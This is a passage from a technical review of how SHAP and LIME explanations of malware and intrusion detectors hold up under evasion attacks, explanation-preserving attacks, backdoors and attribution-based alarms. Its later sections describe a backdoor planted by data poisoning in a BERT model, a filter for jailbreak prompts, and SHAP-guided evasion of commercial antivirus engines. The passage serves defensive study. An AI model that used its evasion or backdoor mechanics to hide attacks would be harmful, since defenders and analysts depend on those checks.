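| XGBoost | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.135 |

At 1%, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.082 to 0.113 for the forest and 0.170 to 0.210 for XGBoost, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. The single tree has a mean of 0.162 but a median of only 0.037 across pairs of original and altered flows. Most alterations changed its explanations little and a few changed them a lot, as one would expect from a model with few but large jumps.

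Quadrupling the scale of the changes increased the drift by 95% for the forest and by only 29% for XGBoost. With a smooth detector and such small changes, the drift would roughly quadruple. Perhaps many flows lie next to a threshold. For example, a flow whose packets all have the same size has zero variance, and even a tiny increase could push it past the lowest threshold for that feature. If so, limiting an attacker to smaller edits would do little to protect XGBoost's explanations.

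### Drift under evasion attacks

Tolay's changes were random, whereas Rajhans and Khawarey measured drift under deliberate attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (February 2026). They trained small neural networks to detect phishing pages and malicious traffic in the public UNSW-NB15 dataset, then attacked them with FGSM and PGD at ten strengths, from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They defined drift as the average absolute change in each feature's SHAP value over 256 test inputs.

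At full strength, FGSM reduced the phishing detector's accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.30. Attributions drifted most for features that describe redirects and external resources. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the features with the most influence on the detector's errors also drift most. But the three features they name as most influential, which concern insecure forms, dashes in the URL and mismatched domain names, are not among those they name as drifting most.

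PGD did much less damage than FGSM, although it is normally the stronger attack. Its settings are enough to explain this, because ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the permitted 0.3. When Rajhans and Khawarey varied the step size in their July follow-up study, PGD did more damage than FGSM at steps of 0.05 or more.

The July study added random forests, XGBoost and two more datasets of network flows, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, the second of which contains encrypted traffic. It also corrected or changed the description of the phishing data, from 11,000 pages with 30 features to 10,000 with 48, while citing the same source. Since trees have no useful gradients, Rajhans and Khawarey attacked them with three methods that only query the detector:

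- **ZOO** estimates a gradient by making a tiny change to each feature in turn.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that bring the detector closer to an error.
- **HopSkipJump** sees only the verdicts and searches along the boundary between them.

To summarise the drift in one number, they introduced the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). Let D(ε) be the average absolute change per attribution when the attacker may move each feature by up to ε. The index is

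ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

with the integral running from 0 to ε_max = 0.3. They intend a value near 1 to mean stable explanations and a value near 0 to mean that the drift is already at its maximum at very small strengths. They calculated it with TreeSHAP, first for ZOO and then for Square Attack. The last column shows how often the forest had the higher index when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

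| Dataset | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square | XGBoost, Square | Forest higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 4 of 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 5 of 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 | 3 of 5 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 | 4 of 5 |

Rajhans and Khawarey take the lower values for XGBoost to mean that its explanations are more fragile. They suggest this is because a forest averages out its trees' errors while boosting adds up many small corrections, but they did not test whether this is the cause.

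### What the stability index measures

The index divides the drift by its final value, so it reflects the shape of the drift curve but not its size. If drift rises in a straight line, the index is 0.5, whether the final drift is 0.001 or 1. If the attributions never move, the index is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

A low index means that drift rises early and then levels off. Rajhans and Khawarey measured drift at ten evenly spaced strengths, including zero. If drift reaches its maximum at the first strength above zero and stays there, the usual trapezoidal approximation of the integral gives an index of 1/18, or 0.056, which is XGBoost's value on HIKARI-2021 under ZOO. So changes of 0.033 standard deviations moved its attributions about as much as changes of 0.3. As in Tolay's data, the smallest edits caused most of the drift, but the index doesn't measure how large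 that drift was.

Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's attributions moved by 0.063 to 0.101 on average, about ten times as much as the forest's 0.008 to 0.010. XGBoost nevertheless gets the better stability index, which reverses the ranking on this dataset. This happens because its drift grows more gradually, starting at 63% of its maximum at the first attack strength, while the forest's starts at 86%. Rajhans and Khawarey recognise this problem and recommend reporting the size of the drift as well as the index.

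The sizes of the drifts are not comparable, because XGBoost's attributions are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities. Depending on the scores involved, XGBoost's drift could be larger or smaller than the forest's.

The ZOO columns also compare the models under different kinds of perturbation. Tiny changes seldom cross one of XGBoost's thresholds, so ZOO's gradient estimates are mostly zero and its direction is close to random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged over all attack strengths was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack, compared with 0.981 without an attack. ZOO was somewhat more effective against the forest, reducing its accuracy from 0.977 to an average of 0.915. XGBoost's index of 0.111 therefore describes its response to near-random noise.

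None of the attacks follows rules that keep the inputs valid. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as having only two or three possible values. If half of all pages have a yes-or-no feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so an attack of strength 0.3, measured in standard deviations, can change a 1 to 0.85, which no real page could produce. In network data, the attacks can also change byte and packet counts independently of each other. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that repairing inputs to satisfy validity rules made such attacks less successful, and it might also change how far the attributions move.

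The July study still supports the narrower conclusion that attributions can move substantially while the verdict stays the same. The two-feature tree above shows how this happens. Tolay's measurements are better evidence for comparing forests with XGBoost, because they express drift relative to the size of the attributions and use the same kind of random change for every detector. But they cover only one dataset and one trained model of each type.

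### Weight decay and adversarial training

Theorem 1 suggests that making the detector smoother would make its attributions steadier. One way to make it smoother is weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. A neural network's L is at most the product of one limit per layer, each depending on the size of that layer's weights, so smaller weights tend to reduce L.

Lin and colleagues tested this on wine-quality data and three image datasets. As they increased weight decay, the Shapley values drifted less under random perturbations. On the wine data, this happened under all three removal rules, with little change in accuracy. Shrinking attributions alone don't explain the result. Flatter scores lead to smaller attributions, which would reduce the drift even if the explanations were no more consistent, but the correlations between the original and perturbed attributions also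 improved. Khan and colleagues likewise found that SHAP values became steadier when they trained networks with a direct limit on L.

Neither group tested a security detector, and Lin and colleagues used random perturbations rather than attacks. Weight decay in this form applies to neural networks, so it doesn't help with XGBoost or random forests.

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that in single-layer models, adversarial training tends to make Integrated Gradients attributions more stable and sparser, with fewer large values. Experiments on tabular and image data confirm that it also makes attributions sparser in deep networks. The results don't cover LIME or the sampling versions of SHAP.

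Sparse attributions would make an evasion harder to hide, provided they also satisfy efficiency. If only the same five of 48 attributions are ever nonzero, their changes must add up to the whole change in score. For Δ = 0.6, spreading the change over five attributions instead of 48 raises the minimum drift from 0.087 to 0.27 and the average change per attribution from 0.0125 to 0.12.

For security detectors, the effect of adversarial training on drift is still unknown. Rajhans and Khawarey used adversarial training in both studies but reported only its effect on accuracy. One of the February results also looks wrong, because attacks designed to cause errors should not raise accuracy as much as reported. After adversarial training, the UNSW-NB15 network had an accuracy of 0.73 without an attack but averaged 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD.

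In July, training on examples from Square Attack increased XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755, but reduced the forest's accuracy from 0.769 to 0.720. The retrained XGBoost model still consists of trees, so its attributions can jump at every threshold and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it.

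## Evasion that leaves the explanation looking normal

The explanation of an evasive file can satisfy every Shapley axiom and still give an analyst little reason to look further. Adding c to the toy file lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes the verdict to benign. The zero-baseline attributions are then 0.25 for a, 0.15 for b and −0.20 for c.

All the Shapley axioms hold, but c is credited with only a third of the 0.6 drop, even though it caused the whole drop. Ranked by absolute attribution, c comes second, behind a trait the file already had.

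Whether c appears depends on which features the display lists. If it lists the evidence for the verdict, which is now "benign", c comes first because it is the only feature with a negative attribution. If it lists the strongest signs of malice, as Drebin's does, c doesn't appear.

### Additions that cover for each other

Suppose another feature, d, has the same effect as c, and adding both has no more effect than adding one. An attacker who adds both still gets a score of 0.3, but c and d now have attributions of only −0.05 each. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other still cancels the suspicious combination.

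An addition gets credit only in orders where it arrives after a and b but before all the other additions. With n interchangeable additions, this happens for each of them in 2 out of every n(n+1)(n+2) orders, so the attributions shrink quickly:

| Additions | a | b | Each addition, Shapley | Each addition, LIME with a very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.075 |
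| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.038 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.055 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |

With three or more additions, each addition's attribution is well below the sampling error of 0.05 targeted earlier. With ten additions, there is a 74% chance that none of them changes the score in any of 20 random orders, in which case permutation sampling gives all ten an attribution of exactly zero.

Removing features directly works only if the analyst removes enough of them at once. For a detector with 48 features, trying every removal of up to four takes 213,052 queries. All of those tests would miss five interchangeable additions, and trying every group of five takes another 1.7 million queries.

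An exact Shapley calculation queries the coalition that contains only a and b, which scores 0.9, but this score isn't visible in the averaged result. A tool that also reported the highest-scoring coalition would show that part of the file classified as benign looks malicious on its own. Some harmless files probably contain such parts too, so an analyst would need to know how common they are.

Redundancy of this kind arises easily in detectors that return probabilities, because a score near zero can hardly fall further. For example, if a detector adds up evidence in log-odds and a file starts at +2 (a probability of 0.88), four additions of −2 each bring it down to −6 (0.002). Removing one of them raises the probability only to 0.018. In log-odds, each addition still counts −2, so explaining the log-odds would be better than explaining the probability for this detector.

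### What it means to preserve an explanation

An explanation-preserving attack must keep the explanation close to the unaltered input's explanation, so its success depends on how one measures closeness. Noppel and Wressnegger allow one explanation to be multiplied by any positive number before the comparison, so only the relative sizes of the attributions count. With three interchangeable additions, the toy file's attributions move by 0.38 in total. After the best rescaling, the distance is 0.17, which is less than the minimum drift of 0.27 that efficiency forces on the unscaled attributions. A display that scales its bars to the largest attribution could hide much of the change in the same way.

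An unchanged list of suspicious traits would look odd next to a benign verdict, so for malware it is more useful to check whether the altered features appear near the top of the list. With ten interchangeable additions, the toy attacker succeeds by both measures, because a and b keep their order and the additions are barely noticeable in a ranking by absolute size.

Noppel and Wressnegger also point out that making explanations more stable protects against an attacker who wants to change the explanation but helps one who wants to keep it. A defender could instead require the explanation to change by some minimum amount whenever the verdict changes, but that would help an attacker who wants any different explanation along with the new verdict. Weight decay, which made Shapley values steadier in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, is therefore not a general defence against attacks on explanations.

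### Attacks on image classifiers

The most detailed evidence for explanation-preserving attacks comes from images. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) attacked two neural networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 photographs that each network had classified correctly. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and the explainer and could change every pixel slightly. The aim was to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label without changing the explanation, a map of the important regions.

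"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" tests four explainers, but not SHAP or LIME. One uses plain gradients, and another, CAM, uses the activity in the network's last convolutional layer. RTS trains a separate network to predict the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. MASK looks for the parts of an image that lower the score most when replaced with noise, which makes it the closest of the four to SHAP and LIME.

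The attack produced the wrong label for 96% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the network and explainer. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two maps as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. On ResNet-50, the overlap with the original map was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS. An ordinary attack, which ignores the explainer, left overlaps of 0.21 and 0.29. The results were similar for a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions.

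The attacker could also choose a completely different explanation. Zhang and colleagues used random patches of the image as target explanations. The attack still produced the wrong label in at least 99% of cases, and the maps resembled the chosen patches. They conclude that an explainer describes only part of what a classifier does, so an attacker can control the label and the explanation separately. The toy detectors f and f₂ are a small example, since they have identical attributions but react differently to the same edit.

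Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this freedom for Integrated Gradients. As with the minimum drift that follows from efficiency, a large change in the score requires a large total change in the attributions, which they measure using the original image as the baseline. They add that the limit may be too loose to stop an attack.

An altered photograph seldom produced a normal-looking map from an explainer it wasn't made for. Photographs altered to preserve RTS's map changed that map by an average of 0.01 per pixel, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack. But they changed CAM's map by 0.17, not much less than the 0.22 from an ordinary attack. This suggests running several explainers of different kinds, though Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target all of them at once.

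Running SHAP alongside LIME is a weaker version of this defence because both methods remove features and query the detector. In the table of interchangeable additions, the same edit hides the additions from both, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the analyst uses.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't use explanations but simplifies each image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the label changes. Smoothing exposed about 99% of the photographs made against MASK and RTS. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade this check, smoothing exposed only 17% of those made against MASK and 3% of those made against RTS, and the explanation maps overlapped with the original maps about as much as before.

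Full knowledge of the classifier and explainer is a strong assumption for an attack on a security product. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2022) partly relaxes it with an attack that uses only the classifier's decisions, and also reports high success rates and explanations similar to the originals. But *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* notes that black-box attacks on explanations typically need many queries and struggle against coarser explainers such as Grad-CAM. Limiting queries or hiding explanations from outsiders would make a detector harder to attack this way.

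These success rates don't carry over directly to malware. An attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts nobody notices, but a permission is either in the manifest or not, and the altered app still has to run. Changing every pixel a little also leaves no short list of altered features for the explanation to show or omit.

### Disguise built into the model

An attacker who controls the detector has an easier task. *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger) describes models in which a secret trigger in the input both changes the classification and manipulates the explanation. In one version, which Baniecki and Biecek list as "full disguise", the trigger reverses the classification, while the explanation stays close to what a clean model would give for the input without the trigger.

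The related experiments in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* used gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that propagates relevance through the network, so they don't show how a backdoor would affect SHAP or LIME explanations. As with other deceptive detectors, the threat comes mainly from suppliers and insiders, though an outsider who learned the trigger could also use it.

### Evidence from security data

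Kuppa and Le-Khac introduced an attack on security detectors that works without knowledge of their internals in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020). One variant changes the explanation but keeps the verdict, and the other changes both. Neither strictly preserves the explanation, but the second comes close to what an evading attacker wants because it lets the attacker steer the explanation of the new verdict.

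Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tried to reproduce the first variant, along with five other attacks, on detectors of phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops. They tested only attacks that keep the verdict. Two of the six change a single input:

| Attack | Target | Attacker's access | Explainers | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Image classifiers | Full knowledge | Gradients, CAM, RTS, MASK | New verdict, same explanation | 96–100% success |
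| Kuppa and Le-Khac, first variant | Android malware data (Drebin) | Black-box | Gradient-based | Same verdict, new explanation | At least 97.5% success |
| The same, rerun by Mia and Pritom | Four security datasets | Black-box | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Same verdict, new explanation | 0% on three datasets, 8% on the fourth |
| Second input attack run by Mia and Pritom | Four security datasets | Black-box | SHAP | Same verdict, new explanation | Feature ranks hardly changed |

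Kuppa and Le-Khac published no code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the attack from its description. They also used different data and only 50 inputs per dataset, compared with 1,000 in the original. Because of these differences, their result of zero doesn't prove that the attack can't work, but it is a good reason not to rely on the original figure of 97.5%.

Even the successful attacks look doubtful. The attack took between two and 27 minutes per input. In the successful case that Mia and Pritom show, the correlation between the feature rankings before and after the attack was 0.975, so the explanation barely changed. The attack also gave a domain name a fractional length, which no real domain name has.

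The attack on SHAP did no better. The rank correlation was 0.92 for one malicious file, where most of the changes in rank were among the least important features, and between 0.95 and 1 in the other cases. Some of the altered values were far outside the range of the original data.

The four attacks that succeeded all manipulate the model or the explainer's background data. One retrains the detector to mislead LIME. On the intrusion data, it lowered the LIME relevance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14 and moved that feature from first place to third. It also lowered the detector's F1 score from 82.1 to 76.9, which an ordinary accuracy test might reveal.

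Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mia and Pritom tested whether real malware can evade a detector while the SHAP or LIME explanation stays the same. The evidence for these two methods consists of constructed examples, such as the toy file, and edits that stay inside LIME's bins. The examples prove that the axioms don't prevent such an evasion, but they don't show that it is easy against a deployed detector.

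### Letting random subsets vote

One method, *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, March 2026), does guarantee that altered features show up in the explanation, but it only explains classifiers that decide by vote. In these ensembles, a base model labels many random subsets of k input features, with the other features masked, and the most common label wins. Researchers already use such ensembles to resist evasion, because an attacker who alters a few features affects only the subsets that contain them.

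EnsembleSHAP takes each vote for the winning label and divides it equally among the k features that took part. For an input with d features, the importance of feature i is

α_i = (1/k) × P(the subset contains i and votes for the winning label)

Each feature is in a share k/d of the subsets, so feature i's importance equals 1/d times the probability that a subset containing i votes for the winner. The importances add up to the winner's share of the vote, which is a form of efficiency, although the total is the whole vote share and not a difference from an empty input. Symmetry also holds, but Wang and Jia give up the null-player axiom and additivity. A feature the base model ignores can therefore get a positive importance by being in subsets that vote for the winner.

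They also prove that these importances rank the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values of the ensemble's vote share, so any guarantee about the ranking also covers those Shapley values. The protection therefore comes from the voting, since the same Shapley formula does not protect the toy detector.

The explanation takes almost no extra computation because it reuses votes the ensemble has already collected. Wang and Jia measured about 0.03 seconds per input. Ordinary SHAP, applied to the ensemble with 1,000 coalitions and 1,000 votes per coalition, would need a million calls to the base model. But the ensemble itself needs 1,000 calls per input where a single model needs one, which is a lot for a detector that has to check every file or flow.

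### A certificate for ten features

Suppose a file has ten features and the base model votes on random pairs of them. There are 45 pairs, and each feature is in nine of them. A vote for "benign" adds 1/90, or 0.011, to the benign importance of both features in the pair. The ensemble classifies the original file as malicious by a margin of 0.3, roughly 65% of the votes to 35%. An attacker then alters one feature, and the ensemble classifies the file as benign.

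For that to happen, at least half of the margin, or 15% of all votes, has to switch to "benign". Only pairs that contain the altered feature can switch. The altered feature gets half of each vote, so its importance for the new label rises by at least 0.15/2 = 0.075. With 45 votes, the closest split to this margin is 29 to 16, so seven votes have to switch and the rise is 0.078. Every other feature shares only one pair with the altered feature, so its importance can rise by at most 0.011.

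The altered feature therefore ranks first unless another feature already had a benign importance above 0.064. Such a feature would need benign votes in at least six of its nine pairs. Only 16 pairs voted "benign" before the attack, so at most three features could meet that requirement. The altered feature is always among the top four, whatever the base model computes. This holds only if the list ranks evidence for the new verdict, as in the display that put c first in the toy file.

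Wang and Jia's theorem generalises this argument. The attacker may alter up to T features, and the explanation lists the e most important ones. The theorem gives a number r such that at least r of the altered features must be on the list. The proof is by contradiction. If fewer than r were on the list, some unaltered features would rank above the missing altered ones. But the altered features together must have gained enough votes to change the verdict, while unaltered features can gain votes only from subsets that also contain altered features. If the smallest possible gain of the altered features exceeds what the unaltered ones can reach, that ranking is impossible.

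The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker alters more features, because the required gain can be spread over all of them. For the same ten features and the same margin:

| Altered features | Smallest average gain per altered feature | Largest gain of any other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

With three altered features, this comparison no longer guarantees anything. The theorem's second comparison, which considers several unaltered features together, helps here only if the original importances were nearly equal. A larger margin or smaller subsets relative to the number of features would strengthen the guarantee. For malware, the limit on the number of changes is a serious restriction, since attackers can easily add features to an app.

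The certificate is also computed from the unaltered input's margin and importances, so an analyst who has only the altered file can't compute it. A security team could compute it for malware it already has, to learn how visible an evasion of those files would have to be. Because the ensemble samples its votes, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, which was 99% in Wang and Jia's experiments.

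The proof assumes that the new winner gains at least half of the original margin, which can be false when there are more than two labels. Suppose three labels have 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes, and an attack moves 6 points from the first label to the second and 15 points to the third. The labels then have 29%, 36% and 35%, so the second label wins after gaining only 6 points, less than half of the original 20-point margin. This gap in the proof doesn't affect detectors that only decide between malicious and benign.

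### How well EnsembleSHAP finds altered words

Wang and Jia tested the method on text, where each word is a feature, with the language model BERT as the base model. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data and then inserted the trigger word "cf" three times into each test text. On film reviews from the IMDb dataset, EnsembleSHAP ranked 89.2% of these triggers among the five most important words, compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. These rates are measurements that the theorem does not certify, because it covers changes to existing features and the attack inserts new words.

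The comparison isn't quite fair to Shapley values. To save time, Wang and Jia computed them for the base model instead of the ensemble they were explaining, and allowed only 1,000 queries per text. For a 200-word review, that is enough for about five random orderings of the words. The methods were closer on SST-2, a dataset of much shorter sentences. Without an attack, deleting the 20% of words ranked most important changed the ensemble's prediction for 68% of sentences with EnsembleSHAP and 66% with KernelSHAP, compared with 70% and 28% on IMDb's longer reviews. Some of EnsembleSHAP's advantage on long texts therefore probably comes from the small number of samples given to the alternatives.

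Voting has an advantage when several features have the same effect. A subset with a fifth of the words often contains only one of the three triggers, so the base model's vote shows what that trigger does without the others. Removing one trigger from the full text wouldn't show this, just as removing c from the toy file changes nothing while d remains.

They also used EnsembleSHAP to explain a filter that rejects jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its rules. The filter used Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. EnsembleSHAP was usually better than LIME at finding the harmful request inside the prompt, but LIME's recall was slightly higher for one type of prompt (0.289 against 0.287). BERT and Vicuna-7B are far behind current language models, and none of the tests involved executable files or network traffic.

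Wang and Jia report a certified result for images from the ImageNette dataset. If an attacker altered five patches, at least 84% of the altered patches would be among the top 5% of features. However, the gap in the proof applies to their image datasets, because these have ten or more labels.

Voting over small subsets can also make a detector less accurate. If the toy detector votes on pairs of its three features, only the pair of a and b counts as malicious. The vote therefore labels the unaltered file benign by two to one, although the detector flags it with a score of 0.9 when given all three features. Wang and Jia train their text model on masked inputs so that it can classify fragments, but a fragment may not contain enough of a suspicious combination for the model to recognise it. Their image ensembles, which used 5% of the patches at a time, classified 72%, 94% and 70% of unaltered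 images correctly on the three datasets.

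## Attributions as an alarm for defenders and a guide for attackers

The explanation of a single evasive file may look normal to an analyst, but a program that has processed thousands of explanations might still detect an anomaly. Some researchers therefore train a second model on attributions to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones. Others use attributions to find which features would most affect the verdict if altered, which can also help attackers evade detection.

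### From explanation to alarm

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tested whether attributions could reveal attacks on image classifiers. They expected a small perturbation to change an image's fragile features but leave sturdier ones, such as a car's wheels, intact, so the attributions for an attacked image should mix traits of two classes. In one example, a car image was perturbed so that the classifier labeled it a cat, and its attributions partly resembled those of both ordinary cars and ordinary cats.

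Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of the pixels. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, this gave 640 numbers per image. They trained a second neural network to separate 19,463 ordinary images from 10,134 attacked ones. Its AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The results were about the same (0.965 and 0.973) for kinds of attack they had left out of the training data.

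None of these attacks was designed to avoid the alarm. Fidel and colleagues leave that kind of attack to future work and remark that it would not be trivial, because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. That is weak protection, since attacks that only query a model need no gradients.

Exact attributions also contain no information beyond the input and the detector. An ideal alarm with access to both would do at least as well without attributions, which can only make it easier to learn to tell evasive files from harmless ones. If the toy attacker adds c, the file has the same features as a harmless file with a, b and c. The two files then have identical attributions, so no alarm based on attributions can separate them.

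### An alarm for network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices. They trained a neural network to detect malicious flows and computed 39 SHAP values for each flow. Their alarm is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It learns from clean flows only. If z is a flow's list of attributions and ẑ the reconstruction, the alarm flags the flow when

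‖z − ẑ‖² > τ

with τ = 0.02, the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation data.

The tests used FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that reverses the classification. The comparison model had the same architecture but was adversarially trained with FGSM examples.

| | SHAP alarm | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM flows missed | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD flows missed | 0% | 7.9% |
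| DeepFool flows missed | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| False alarms on clean flows | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The most striking result is on DeepFool, where the SHAP alarm had a false negative rate of 0.0096 and the comparison model had a rate of 0.335. The SHAP alarm's training data included none of the three attacks, so it did not succeed by memorising them. FGSM was the only attack in the comparison model's training data, which may partly explain its high rate on DeepFool.

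The other test conditions favoured the alarm. The attacker knew everything about the intrusion detector but tried only to change its verdict, not to evade the alarm. The perturbations were limited only in size, with no rules to keep each flow's features consistent. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from the 33rd most important feature to the second. Such a jump is easy to detect, but the attacked flows may have combined timings and packet sizes in ways that real traffic never does. In that case, a simple consistency check might have caught many of them without SHAP.

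It is also unclear what the alarm learned. Sharma and colleagues' formula for its training data includes only malicious flows. If taken literally, the formula means the alarm learned to recognise explanations of malicious traffic. A malicious flow that evades detection has a lower score, so by efficiency its attributions have a lower sum, which could be enough to trigger the alarm. Harmless flows also have low scores, so they might trigger it too. The reported false alarm rate would be reassuring only if the 10,000 clean test flows included plenty of harmless traffic, but the paper doesn't break them down by class. Another reporting problem is that the importance values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the alarm missed 52 flows from one attack and 96 from the other.

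Even if the error rates are right, most alarms could be false. If 100 of a million flows are evasive, the alarm would catch about 99 of them and flag 4,500 clean flows, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

### What an adaptive test needs

Attribution alarms work better in some settings than in others. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to an input and measures how much the classifier's output and its Integrated Gradients attributions change. The paper compares this alarm with an older one that measures how widely an input's attributions spread. The table shows each alarm's AUC averaged over several attacks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

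| Images and network | Attribution spread | PASA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Individual results differ even more than the averages. At a false alarm rate of 1%, PASA caught 82% of the images from one strong attack on ResNet, but 7% on VGG and 2% on MNIST. A study of one dataset and one network, such as the intrusion study, therefore can't show that an alarm works in general.

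*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for testing an alarm. The attacker may not know the alarm exists, may know its type but not its parameters, or may know everything about it. Fidel et al. and Sharma et al. tested only attackers who didn't know about the alarm. Bhusal et al. tested PASA against an attacker who knew about it, and report that the attack took more computation and that PASA remained competitive.

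One such test is seldom enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all of them, so testers have to design an attack for each defence.

In a test of an attribution alarm, an attack should count as successful only if the detector's score is below its threshold, the alarm's error is below τ, and a real file or flow could produce the input. The tester should set τ beforehand on separate, ordinary traffic that includes harmless flows. The tester should also run the same attacker against an alarm that reads the raw features, to learn whether the attributions helped. The hardest cases would be explanation-preserving attacks and evasions whose attributions resemble those of common harmless traffic.

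### Do explanations point to the altered features?

An alarm can work even if the explanation highlights the wrong features, but an analyst who wants to know what the attacker did needs the right ones. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) tested eight models to see whether the explanations highlighted the right features. Five models detected Windows malware from its recorded behaviour (the CuckooTrace dataset), two detected it from the file's static properties (EMBER), and one classified MNIST digits. Amich and Eshete used LIME to explain the malware models and SHAP to explain the digit model.

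For each altered input, they looked at the attributions of the features the attacker had changed. In a malware detector, a change matches the evasion if its attribution points towards "benign" and conflicts with it if the attribution points towards "malicious". Averaged over the eight models, only 55% of the altered inputs had more than half of their changes match the evasion, and 36% of all changes conflicted with it.

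These averages combine very different results. On EMBER, more than half of the changes matched in at least 95% of the altered files. On CuckooTrace, that was true of between 33% and 67% of the altered files, depending on the model.

A change with the wrong sign can mean either that the attacker wasted a change or that the explanation is wrong. Amich and Eshete mostly treat it as a weakness of the attack, though they acknowledge that LIME and SHAP can be inaccurate. Their second experiment helps to separate the two causes. It let the attacker use explanations of the unaltered input to choose which features to change:

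| Detector | Wrong-way changes, without guidance | With guidance | Still detected, without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, CuckooTrace | 39% | 6% | 22% | 0% |
| Random forest, CuckooTrace | 61% | 51% | 19% | 0% |
| LightGBM, EMBER | 7% | 3% | 56% | 27% |
| Neural network, EMBER | 5% | 3% | 12% | 12% |

In a logistic regression, adding a particular feature always pushes the score in the same direction. Guidance removed most of the changes with the wrong sign there, so the unguided attacker had probably wasted many of them. With the random forest, half of the changes still had the wrong sign after guidance, yet every altered sample evaded detection. The forest's features interact, so a change can help in combination with others even if its attribution has the wrong sign. For such a detector, an analyst shouldn't assume that the features with benign attributions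 are the ones the attacker changed.

Guidance reduced accuracy under attack by an average of 13 percentage points across all eight models. These experiments changed feature vectors and did not produce working malware, so they may overstate the danger. Computing explanations also takes extra queries to the model, which may account for some of the attacks' improvement.

### Guidance that transfers to other detectors

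In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (2021), Sun, Wang and colleagues went further and rebuilt the altered apps. They introduced the Accrued Malicious Magnitude (AMM), which ranks features for a detector as a whole. A feature's AMM is the range of its SHAP values multiplied by the number of samples in which its SHAP value is above average. A feature has a high AMM if it can shift the score a lot and does so in many files.

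They used Drebin's features and compared AMM with a simple baseline that counts how often each feature occurs in malicious and harmless apps. Both strategies altered 75 features. A LightGBM detector, another ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, caught 97% of the original malware, 77% after the count-based changes and 14% after the AMM-based changes. SHAP values were therefore far more useful to an attacker than the frequencies, although they took six hours to compute instead of ten seconds.

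The advantage was smaller against 60 commercial antivirus engines, about which the attacker knew nothing:

| Malware | Engines that flagged it, on average |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33.7 |
| Altered by frequency | 27.4 |
| Altered by AMM | 23.3 |

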